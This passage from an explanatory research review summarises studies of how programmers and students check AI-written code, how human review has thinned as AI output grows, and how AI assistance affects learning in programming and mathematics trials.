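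The results fit the idea that knowing the subject helps people direct an agent and recover from its mistakes. They don't show that experts check more often, because Claude rated expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and who corrected whom. Users may also have looked more expert when their sessions happened to go well.

Firm evidence of success meant signs such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit approval. The timetable program with the silent defect would have met that standard. Experts may avoid more of these hidden errors than novices, but we can't tell from the session records.

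### Review at a company that doubled its output

In many software teams, a programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

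Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The percentages alone don't show how much the amount of unreviewed code grew, because the number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The table applies the percentages to these counts.

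| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this estimate, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that went through with no human review rose about ninefold. Some reviewers who approved without commenting may have read the code carefully and found no problems.

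Reviewers did not seem to trust AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely than others to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer from first review to completion. Human review became rarer mainly because there was too much to review. In the cost model, each extra review took time from people who already had twice as many to do.

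People may also be checking code less in leading open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that these projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. This is weaker evidence of reduced checking than the fall in reviewed pull requests, because comments per line can also fall when AI writes longer code for the same job.

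### What reverts miss

The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly at the company He and colleagues studied. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem, so reverts should have become more common if less human review had let many more serious errors through. Developers opened bug fixes soon after AI-written changes somewhat more often than after other changes, but they also opened new features more often by nearly the same margin, so they were probably just more active overall.

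This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Automated reviews may have caught many of the errors that people used to catch, or the missing human reviews may not have been catching many.

The revert rate may not rise when less checking lets more defects through, because a team can revert a change only if someone notices the problem and traces it to that change. Suppose 10 percent of changes contain a defect and the team notices and reverts a fifth of those changes. The revert rate is 2 percent. If the defect rate doubles to 20 percent but the team notices and reverts only a tenth of the defective changes, the revert rate is still 2 percent.

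Teams often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or faults in new AI-written code. Many defects also had little time to surface, because the share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026.

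Counting reverts is especially likely to miss security flaws, because the code usually works until someone attacks it. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on code before and after each change. Changes introduced 0.47 possible flaws per 1,000 added lines when agents had written more than 99 percent of the code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote it all. Two of the scanner's rules produced 46 percent of the findings, and not every finding is a flaw that an attacker could use. The kinds of project may also have differed between the groups, so the comparison doesn't show how many flaws closer checking would have prevented.

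## Surveys and interviews: what programmers say about their checking

Company records miss any check that leaves no trace in the tool. Researchers can ask people about these checks, but people's impressions of their own work with AI can be badly wrong.

The best-known example is an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (METR, 2026). Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20 percent.

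METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools. However, METR knows of no other study that compares developers' estimates of their speed-up with a measurement of it.

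Newer estimates are also hard to take at face value. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

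People who misjudge how much AI speeds them up may still report their checking accurately. To estimate a speed-up, they have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, whereas to describe their checking they mostly have to remember what they did. But they also know they're expected to say they checked carefully. In the coding-agent experiment with silent defects, people's ratings of their own thoroughness were informative mainly when compared with their other ratings. Surveys are probably also more reliable when they compare several answers from the same person.

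### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers who use coding agents about two kinds of checking: reviewing the code an agent writes, and looking closely at the actions it asks to take. The survey ran in August and September 2026 and received 583 submissions. The researchers rejected about two-thirds, mostly because the respondent had finished implausibly quickly, failed an attention check or submitted twice. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that an AI wrote it. The final sample was 203 developers, half of whom used agents daily.

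The table shows how many developers in each group often approved at least one type of action without close review.

| Group | Often approved without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy problem with agents | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Knew of none | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The difference between the first two groups is not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with careful code reviewers being anywhere from 19 percentage points less likely to 7 points more likely to approve actions this way, so the two habits could still be related. But most people who said they reviewed code carefully also admitted approving some actions without a close look, which a wish to appear careful can't explain.

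Developers can return to code later and see exactly what changed, but they have to judge an action in the middle of a task, before it has any effect. This difference may explain the gap. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines beside the old ones, were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, without checking them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

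The survey covered seven types of action. The share of developers who often approved them without close review ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside tools. If these habits were unrelated, at least 81 percent of developers would have had one or more of them (1 − 0.79<sup>7</sup> = 0.81). Only 64 percent did, so the same developers tend to have several of them.

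Developers who let agents work more independently also approved actions without close review more often, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. These developers may still watch the agent and interrupt it, as usage records suggest some long-time users do. In the survey, 57 percent of developers said they watched and stepped in when necessary, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether those developers approved more freely.

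None of these figures measures over-reliance, because the survey did not ask whether any of the approved actions caused harm.

### Why awareness of incidents may not cause carelessness

We can't conclude from the table that hearing about incidents makes developers careless, or even that it fails to make them more careful, because the developers who knew of problems may differ from the rest in other ways. People who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and also have more prompts to get through.

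To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose half of all developers handle a constant stream of prompts and the other half see only a few.

| | Know of an incident | Often approve without close review |
|---|---|---|
| Many prompts | 95% | 85% |
| Few prompts | 50% | 40% |

Suppose also that knowing of an incident doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Then 69 percent of developers who know of one would still approve without close review, compared with 44 percent of developers who don't know of one. That 25-point gap is almost the same as the gap in the survey.

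Most of the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of approving without close review were 2.8 times as high for developers who knew of an incident as for those who did not, compared with 3.0 times before the adjustment. However, the adjustment did not account for the number of prompts each person handled, which may vary widely even among people who use agents every day.

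It is also unknown whether the awareness or the carelessness came first. Someone who approves everything is more likely to see their own agent do something alarming, so carelessness could lead to awareness. Developers who pay attention to security may also be quicker to admit that their own approvals are careless. Researchers could test whether awareness changes behaviour by telling a random half of developers about real incidents and then counting how many planted dangerous requests each half catches. The flight-simulator experiment was similar, and the students it taught about automation errors followed fewer wrong directives.

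### Checking more of the time but less of the code

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed the same professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Of the 158 eligible engineers who answered the first survey, 95 also answered the second, a dropout rate of 40 percent. The engineers rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on six tasks, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more).

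Their work shifted towards verification. The average rating for designing, writing and reorganising code fell from 2.51 to 2.40, while the average for reviewing, testing and debugging rose from 2.77 to 2.92. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, nor was the change for any single task, but the gap between the two averages widened significantly (p = 0.006). Both averages stayed below 3, so the engineers typically felt that AI had slightly reduced the time they spent on verification. Verification took up a larger share of their work because AI had reduced their time writing code even more.

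For reviewing code, 40 percent of engineers gave a higher rating the second time and 23 percent gave a lower one. One engineer recalled that six months earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking." Another said AI had increased the time they spent asking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable.

The survey can't show whether experience with AI caused any of these changes. Vella and Blincoe didn't ask how long people had used AI before the study, and 82 percent of the engineers changed their combination of tools between the two rounds. Engineers who had given up on AI could not take part, and those who became disillusioned may have been more likely to drop out. Most of the answers also predate coding agents, which write much more code at a time.

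Programmers can shift towards verification and still check their code less thoroughly if AI also increases the amount of code. The table shows a hypothetical programmer who spends 30 hours a week on code and can properly check 200 lines an hour.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours writing code or directing the AI | 24 | 15 |
| Hours checking | 6 | 15 |
| Share of time spent checking | 20% | 50% |
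| Lines produced | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Lines checked | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Share of lines checked | 100% | 50% |

With AI, this programmer spends two and a half times as long on checking but produces five times as much code, so half of it goes unchecked. They could read all 6,000 lines by going twice as fast, but they would then spend half as much time on each line. The share of code that people check falls whenever output grows faster than checking time, unless they also check faster.

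This is how a survey can find a shift towards verification while company records show more changes going through without human review. It also fits what developers told Wu and colleagues. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The programmer in the example may still be relying on AI sensibly if the unchecked half contains only routine code. But if they choose at random what to check, half of the errors will be in code they never looked at.

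### Which scientists report the greatest gains

Scientists write a lot of code, often with little training in programming. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) questioned 868 scientists who program, almost all in the United States, for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. Those who used AI rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that AI helped them finish programming tasks faster. The researchers averaged these ratings to measure how productive the scientists felt.

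Less experienced programmers felt that AI helped them more, and so did scientists who made less use of testing, code review and version control (software that records each change to the code). Experience made little difference to how productive scientists felt if they used these practices a lot, but among those who used them little, beginners reported larger gains than experienced programmers.

The best single predictor of the productivity score was how many lines of AI-written code people typically accepted at once. The correlation was 0.31, and it was still 0.28 when O'Brien and colleagues left out a statement about producing more lines of code. The number of lines accepted explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores. Programming experience and the use of development practices together explained 4 percent.

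People who accept large blocks without checking them may feel productive because they save the checking time immediately, while any errors cause trouble later or for someone else. But beginners may also be right that AI helps them most, since they have the most trouble writing code themselves. A few scientists also described generating the outline of a whole project and then revising it heavily, so accepting a large block doesn't mean leaving it unchanged. The first version of the paper was titled *More code, less validation*, but its analysis doesn't measure how carefully anyone validated AI-written code, so the later, more neutral title fits the evidence better.

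### How researchers decide that code is right

The same survey asked scientists to describe one recent task they had done with AI and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 of these accounts, of which 506 were clear enough to classify. An account could mention several checks.

| Check | Share of accounts |
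|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |

These figures are minimums, because people who wrote that they ran the code may also have examined the result without saying so. How much a check achieves also depends on the task. Looking at a chart is enough to show whether its bars have changed colour, but code that merges two datasets can run without an error and still drop or duplicate records. Some scientists dealt with this by making a small dataset for which they knew the right answer.

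More experienced programmers did not report more checks or different kinds of checks than less experienced ones. This seems to conflict with the coding-agent experiment, in which people with better Python skills fixed more silent defects, but the same answer may describe different checks. "I ran the code" could mean that a beginner looked for error messages or that an expert tried the case most likely to fail.

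The scientists' confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output was not reliably related to the kind or number of checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (correlation 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). One explanation is that trust in the tool partly replaces checking. But short written answers are a crude record of what people did, so the survey could have missed a real link between checks and confidence.

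One scientist described checking less as the work went on: "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". Eventually, this person mostly just ran the code to see what happened. This makes sense in the cost model because complicated code takes more effort to read, but a successful run is also the weakest evidence of a correct result when the code is complicated. This is one person's account, and the survey did not measure how common the pattern is.

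### Junior developers and the rule they describe

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers at companies in Brazil. The main consideration they described in choosing between AI and working by hand was whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". They typically used AI for page layouts, simple data operations and tests, and avoided it for decisions about a system's overall structure or a client's business rules.

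This rule is sensible for beginners because it lets them avoid using AI on tasks where their checks would find few errors. But the newcomers did not always follow it. One had AI write a business rule he didn't understand for a financial project. The client noticed an error in it, and the team had to reverse some operations. Another used AI to connect a program to Google Maps, which he didn't know how to do, and still felt uneasy after asking a colleague to review the result. Most of the group said AI made them more independent, for instance by letting them finish work in programming languages they hadn't mastered. They probably could not have checked all of that work properly.

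The scientists' answers also suggest that many beginners don't follow such a rule. Those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to be more confident in the AI than in their own ability to do the task they described. They may have been using AI where they were least able to judge its work. But even someone who could not have written a program can find some of its errors by running it.

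Three of the 13 newcomers, including the one whose business rule failed, also had limited choice about using AI because their companies set deadlines on the assumption that they would. A junior developer who can't check a result may still use it if writing the code by hand would mean missing the deadline.

Nearly all of the newcomers said that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves. One said that AI takes away critical thinking and that his colleagues had become hostage to it, but that he used it only for explanations and learning. Two were somewhat worried about themselves, and one of them said that even losing his preferred AI tool would wreck him. The others may have been right, since several described habits such as studying the AI's code before using it or practising without AI. But people who work with AI every day have few chances to find out how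 well they would manage without it, and Bastos and Ribeiro did not test this.

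## Trials of what people learn when an AI helps

Several trials have tested how well people manage without AI after using it to learn or practise something. Researchers decide at random who may use AI, then give everyone the same problems to solve without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of ordinary use can't replace such trials, because those records show what people produce with AI, not what they learn from it.

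### Why learning matters for checking

People need to know something about a subject to judge an AI's work in it. If they let the AI do the exercises that would have taught them the subject, they may be unable to catch its errors later. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*, Wharton School professor Hamsa Bastani worried that people who use AI as a crutch will never build the skills they need to use it well.

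The argument is that people learn less when an AI helps them, and that people who have learned less then miss more errors. The trials mostly examine only the first claim, usually with a test on the material. None of the trials described here ended by giving people faulty AI output and counting the errors they caught, so they don't show whether the second claim is true.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether less skilled people miss more of an AI's errors. People with better Python skills fixed more of a coding agent's silent defects, but self-rated skill made no difference when programmers judged AI-written assertions. Someone who knows nothing about a programming library will clearly struggle to notice that an AI has misused it, but nobody has measured how many more errors a person misses if they score, for example, 10 points lower on a test.

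### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the trial that comes closest to measuring the ability to check. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, to learn Trio, a Python library none of them had used, for writing programs that do several things at once.

The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes in total to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and code that fetches records and handles missing ones. All of them had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because they didn't want minor syntax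 errors to affect the scores.

PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), where a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77 percent of the people without AI.

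AI users did not finish significantly faster, even though the assistant could have written both solutions immediately. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. All 26 AI users completed both tasks. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, but the group without AI still learned more.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they suggest, plausibly, that learners who get working code from an assistant run into fewer errors and so get less practice working out what went wrong. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median AI user. Some of these errors involved ideas that the quiz tested, such as forgetting to wait for a function that runs in the background.

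Debugging is also the skill that matters most for checking an AI's code. However, people answering a debugging question usually know there is an error to find, while a programmer reading an assistant's code doesn't know whether there is one. The quiz may therefore not measure how well people notice errors in ordinary work.

### How they used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

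| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
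| Repeatedly had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. These averages don't establish that AI does no harm to people who use it to understand things.

But the trial randomised only access to AI, so it can't show whether asking for explanations protects learning. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and stronger programmers may have chosen differently from weaker ones. If the 12 high scorers would have averaged 80 percent without AI, for example, then using the assistant lowered their average by 11 points, even though they matched the average of the group without AI.

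The four people in the last row each asked the assistant 5 to 15 times to fix or verify their code. They scored lowest and took longest. They may have been struggling from the start, and four people are too few to prove anything. Still, people who have an assistant check their code may not get the practice they need to check it themselves.

The trial lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, so people who had no further use for Trio had little reason to learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents need less human participation, but they did not test an agent. The finding ran against the commercial interest of Anthropic, where Tamkin works and where Shen did the research on a fellowship.

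### Learning less or forgetting faster

A low score some time after AI-assisted work could mean that people learned less to begin with or that they forgot more quickly. To distinguish these, Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students twice. They gave computer science students at the University of New South Wales, nearly all with at most a year of experience in C, 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. Some had ChatGPT, and the others had Google with its AI features switched off. The analysis covers 55 students.

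Afterwards, the students answered ten open questions without seeing their code. They answered the same ten again 48 hours later.

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent on the programs | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

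At the end of the session, the students with ChatGPT already recalled less than the others, by 12 points, and the gap stayed almost the same afterwards. They must therefore have taken in less while they worked. If they had learned as much but forgotten faster, the gap would have started near zero and grown.

The experiment is weaker evidence that AI has no effect on forgetting. Neither group lost more than two points over the 48 hours, so any difference in forgetting would have been hard to detect. Answering the same questions twice may also have helped both groups remember. The gap between the groups could still widen over a month.

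The quiz covered both general programming ideas and details of the students' own solutions. For one question, students had to recall a line of code they had just submitted. In the web-search group, 85 percent recalled it accurately, compared with 48 percent of the ChatGPT group. People remember code better when they have written it, and someone who forgets the exact line may still understand how it works. The results therefore show a loss of recall more clearly than a loss of programming skill.

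The students with ChatGPT also spent about a third less time on the programs, and a few finished the hardest one in under a minute. Bergh and Vassar can't tell whether these students remembered less because they thought less about the code or because they saw it for less time. The averages also combine 15 ChatGPT users who pasted in the instructions and accepted the answer with 14 who wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it.

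### Giving up once the help has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few minutes of AI help changes how hard people try afterwards. In three online experiments, 1,222 participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that had the answer to each problem and would give it on request. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

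| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is misleading. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI had lost many of its weakest members before the comparison.

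For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on three easy problems before anyone got help, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar with worked solutions to these easy problems, which everyone had already seen. The sidebar disappeared for the final problems, as the AI did, so both groups lost something from the screen. With these better controls, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The gap was 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems, which suggests that differences in initial ability did not cause it.

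The reading experiment used similar controls, with a sidebar of general test-taking tips, and found clear differences in both how many problems people solved and how often they gave up. The evidence that people solved fewer problems after AI help is fairly consistent. Evidence for giving up more often is weaker because it depends on the flawed first experiment and the reading experiment, which had 168 people in its analysis.

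How people used the assistant seemed to matter here too. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints or clarification and 89 percent for those who had the assistant but said they didn't use it. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems, but such a short test could miss differences in ability or motivation.

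Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel more laborious. Practice could also explain part of the result, because the people without AI had just solved 11 fraction problems by themselves, and one of the three final problems was identical to one of those 11. Practice is less likely to explain the reading result, because answering five questions is unlikely to improve anyone's reading much.

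The experiments provide little evidence about learning to program, since most participants could already do simple fractions and nobody had to master an unfamiliar skill. The assistant's answers were also correct, so people who accepted them without checking were not over-relying on it. The effect on persistence could be more relevant, because a programmer used to instant answers might find it more tedious to work through a test case by hand. In the cost model, checking would then take more effort. But programmers can run their code and see what happens, and they usually care whether it works. Liu and colleagues also tested people within minutes of removing the assistant, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

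### Two tutors in a school mathematics trial

The best-known trial of AI and learning, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), compared two versions of GPT-4 as a tutor for about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. GPT Base worked like an ordinary chatbot, while GPT Tutor gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the full solution. A third group practised without AI.

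Students with GPT Base did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students who practiced without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127 percent better. When everyone took an exam without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had it. This is a relative difference, so a student who would otherwise have scored 60 points would score about 50. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, but its students did no better on the exam than those who had never had AI, so practice scores alone would have greatly overstated what either group had learned.

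Most GPT Base students simply asked for the answer. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time, and students copied its wrong answers onto their worksheets. Copying those answers comes closer to over-reliance than anything in the fraction experiments, at least for students who could have found the mistakes.

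Unlike the other tutor, GPT Tutor gave hints without giving away the answer and worked from teachers' material. The material may have reduced its mistakes, and the trial doesn't separate this advantage from the effect of the hints. Current models make far fewer errors in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so students who copy from them would hand in fewer wrong answers but might learn just as little.

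### Trials that found gains

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, and about 70 percent of these students did.

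On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, the students who had had access to it scored 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI in the second session.

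Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, for example by looking something up. The effect fell to 0.15 standard deviations without the students who admitted breaking the rules, but only to 0.24 without those the supervisors caught. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so cheating can't explain that result.

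Contractor and Reyes also read the students' ChatGPT conversations. Most AI users asked for explanations or otherwise worked alongside the AI, while 9 percent had it do the work for them. These students, probably only six or seven people, had chosen to work that way. Their essays were much better at first, by 1.5 standard deviations, but they had no advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

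An early programming trial also found no sign of harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners trained with or without Codex. On a test the next day, the Codex group averaged 59 percent on writing code, compared with 50 percent for the other group, and 48 percent on modifying code, compared with 35 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

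Some promising results don't show whether AI is better than no AI, because every group received help of some kind.

- In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 British pupils did at least as well in mathematics with an AI tutor as with human tutors. However, expert tutors reviewed every message before the AI sent it, so pupils did not have to catch its errors themselves.
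- *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three AI systems for learning to program, with 54 participants. A week later, the group whose system included a place to run and debug code had improved most.
- *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had 1,047 students in Taipei learning Python, all with the same AI tutor. The trial varied only the order of the practice problems.

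### Combining the trials

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants. On average, AI raised exam scores by 0.14 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average could be a moderate gain or a small loss.

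The average combines two kinds of exam. In three of the studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and the estimated gain was 0.76 standard deviations. In the other seven, nobody could use AI in the exam, and the estimate was −0.06 (confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). Only the second figure describes what students had learned to do by themselves. It gives no sign of an average benefit, but it doesn't establish harm. Six of the ten studies also lacked proper random assignment, so their groups may have differed from the start.

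Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments, not limited to programming, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The two estimates are compatible because their confidence intervals overlap. Many experiments on AI and learning test specially designed tutors, so an average across them may be a poor guide to the effects of the chatbots students use on their own.

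### What separates gains from losses

The trials differ in what they gave people a reason to do. The table shows scores on the first test without AI.

| Material | What participants were working towards | Learned with AI | Learned without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | Finishing fast, for a flat fee | 50% | 67% |
| C programs | Completing three programs, for a gift voucher | 41% | 53% |
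| Fractions, second version | Solving problems, for a flat fee | 71% | 77% |
| Unfamiliar technology | Learning the topic, with prizes for correct answers and good essays | 64% | 56% |

Only the students in the last row could win something by learning. Many people in the other trials presumably saw little value in learning (g in the cost model), so letting the AI do the work was sensible. A course with an unaided exam gives students more reason to learn.

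How people use the time AI saves them may also affect how much they learn. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and students in both groups used nearly all of it. Those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Students who can stop whenever they finish may not use the time this way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found signs of this on a commercial mathematics platform, where students spent less time on problems and learned less from them after ChatGPT appeared. Contractor and Reyes also describe a study of Chinese secondary-school students in which the harm from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Time can't be the whole explanation, however, because the programmers who learned Trio with AI spent about as long as those without it and still learned less.

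The type of material may explain some of the remaining difference. A student can learn facts about gene editing by reading a good explanation, which an AI can provide at any time. Debugging is harder to learn this way because it takes practice at finding faults. If an AI fixes the faults before the learner sees them, the learner misses that practice. This would explain why the gains came from a trial about facts and essays and the clearest losses from one about programming, but nobody has tested both kinds of material in the same trial.

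The same AI may also affect people differently depending on their skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had competed in elite programming contests. The best competitors may use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice. But the study is observational, so the elite group may just have been more motivated.

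The strongest evidence on how people should use AI comes from experiments that randomly assign how they use it. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the trial by Bastani and colleagues, that steered learners towards working with the same tool instead of having it do the work. In four, this steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, learners with a guided tutor learned no more than those with ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores did not improve.

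## Students in courses: who checks and who hands the work over

In the learning trials, researchers usually decided who could use AI, and most participants had little reason to care about the result. In a course, students choose how to use AI, and they have deadlines and grades to think about. Studies of real courses can show what students choose, but most rely on students' own reports.

### From watching beginners to planting errors

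In one of the earliest studies, Prather and colleagues watched beginners use GitHub Copilot. *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) cites this 2023 study as evidence that students accepted solutions without fully understanding them. In 2024, Prather and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they worked with Copilot. According to Hutchison and colleagues, suggestions often misled the less prepared students, who struggled to tell good ones from bad.

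Observing students this closely takes a lot of work. Clover, the completion tool that occasionally suggests a wrong line on purpose, was designed to collect similar evidence automatically. Hutchison and colleagues tried it in the second programming course at Temple University in the United States, where students had an hour to solve a standard exercise. The instructor normally banned AI but allowed it for this session. Students received extra credit regardless of how well they did, and nobody told them that some suggestions would be wrong.

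The acceptance rate averaged about a quarter but varied widely among students. Ten of the 55 never left a line unchanged after accepting it with Tab, while a few accepted far more than the average of 18 lines.

Students who pressed Tab more often also accepted more of the planted errors. Those who more often typed suggestions out by hand accepted fewer, perhaps because typing made them read the suggestions, but students did this only about once each on average. Students who ran their code more often accepted more planted errors. Like the Copilot users described earlier, they may have accepted suggestions first and checked them afterwards. Clover counts accepting an error as a failure even if the student later fixes the line.

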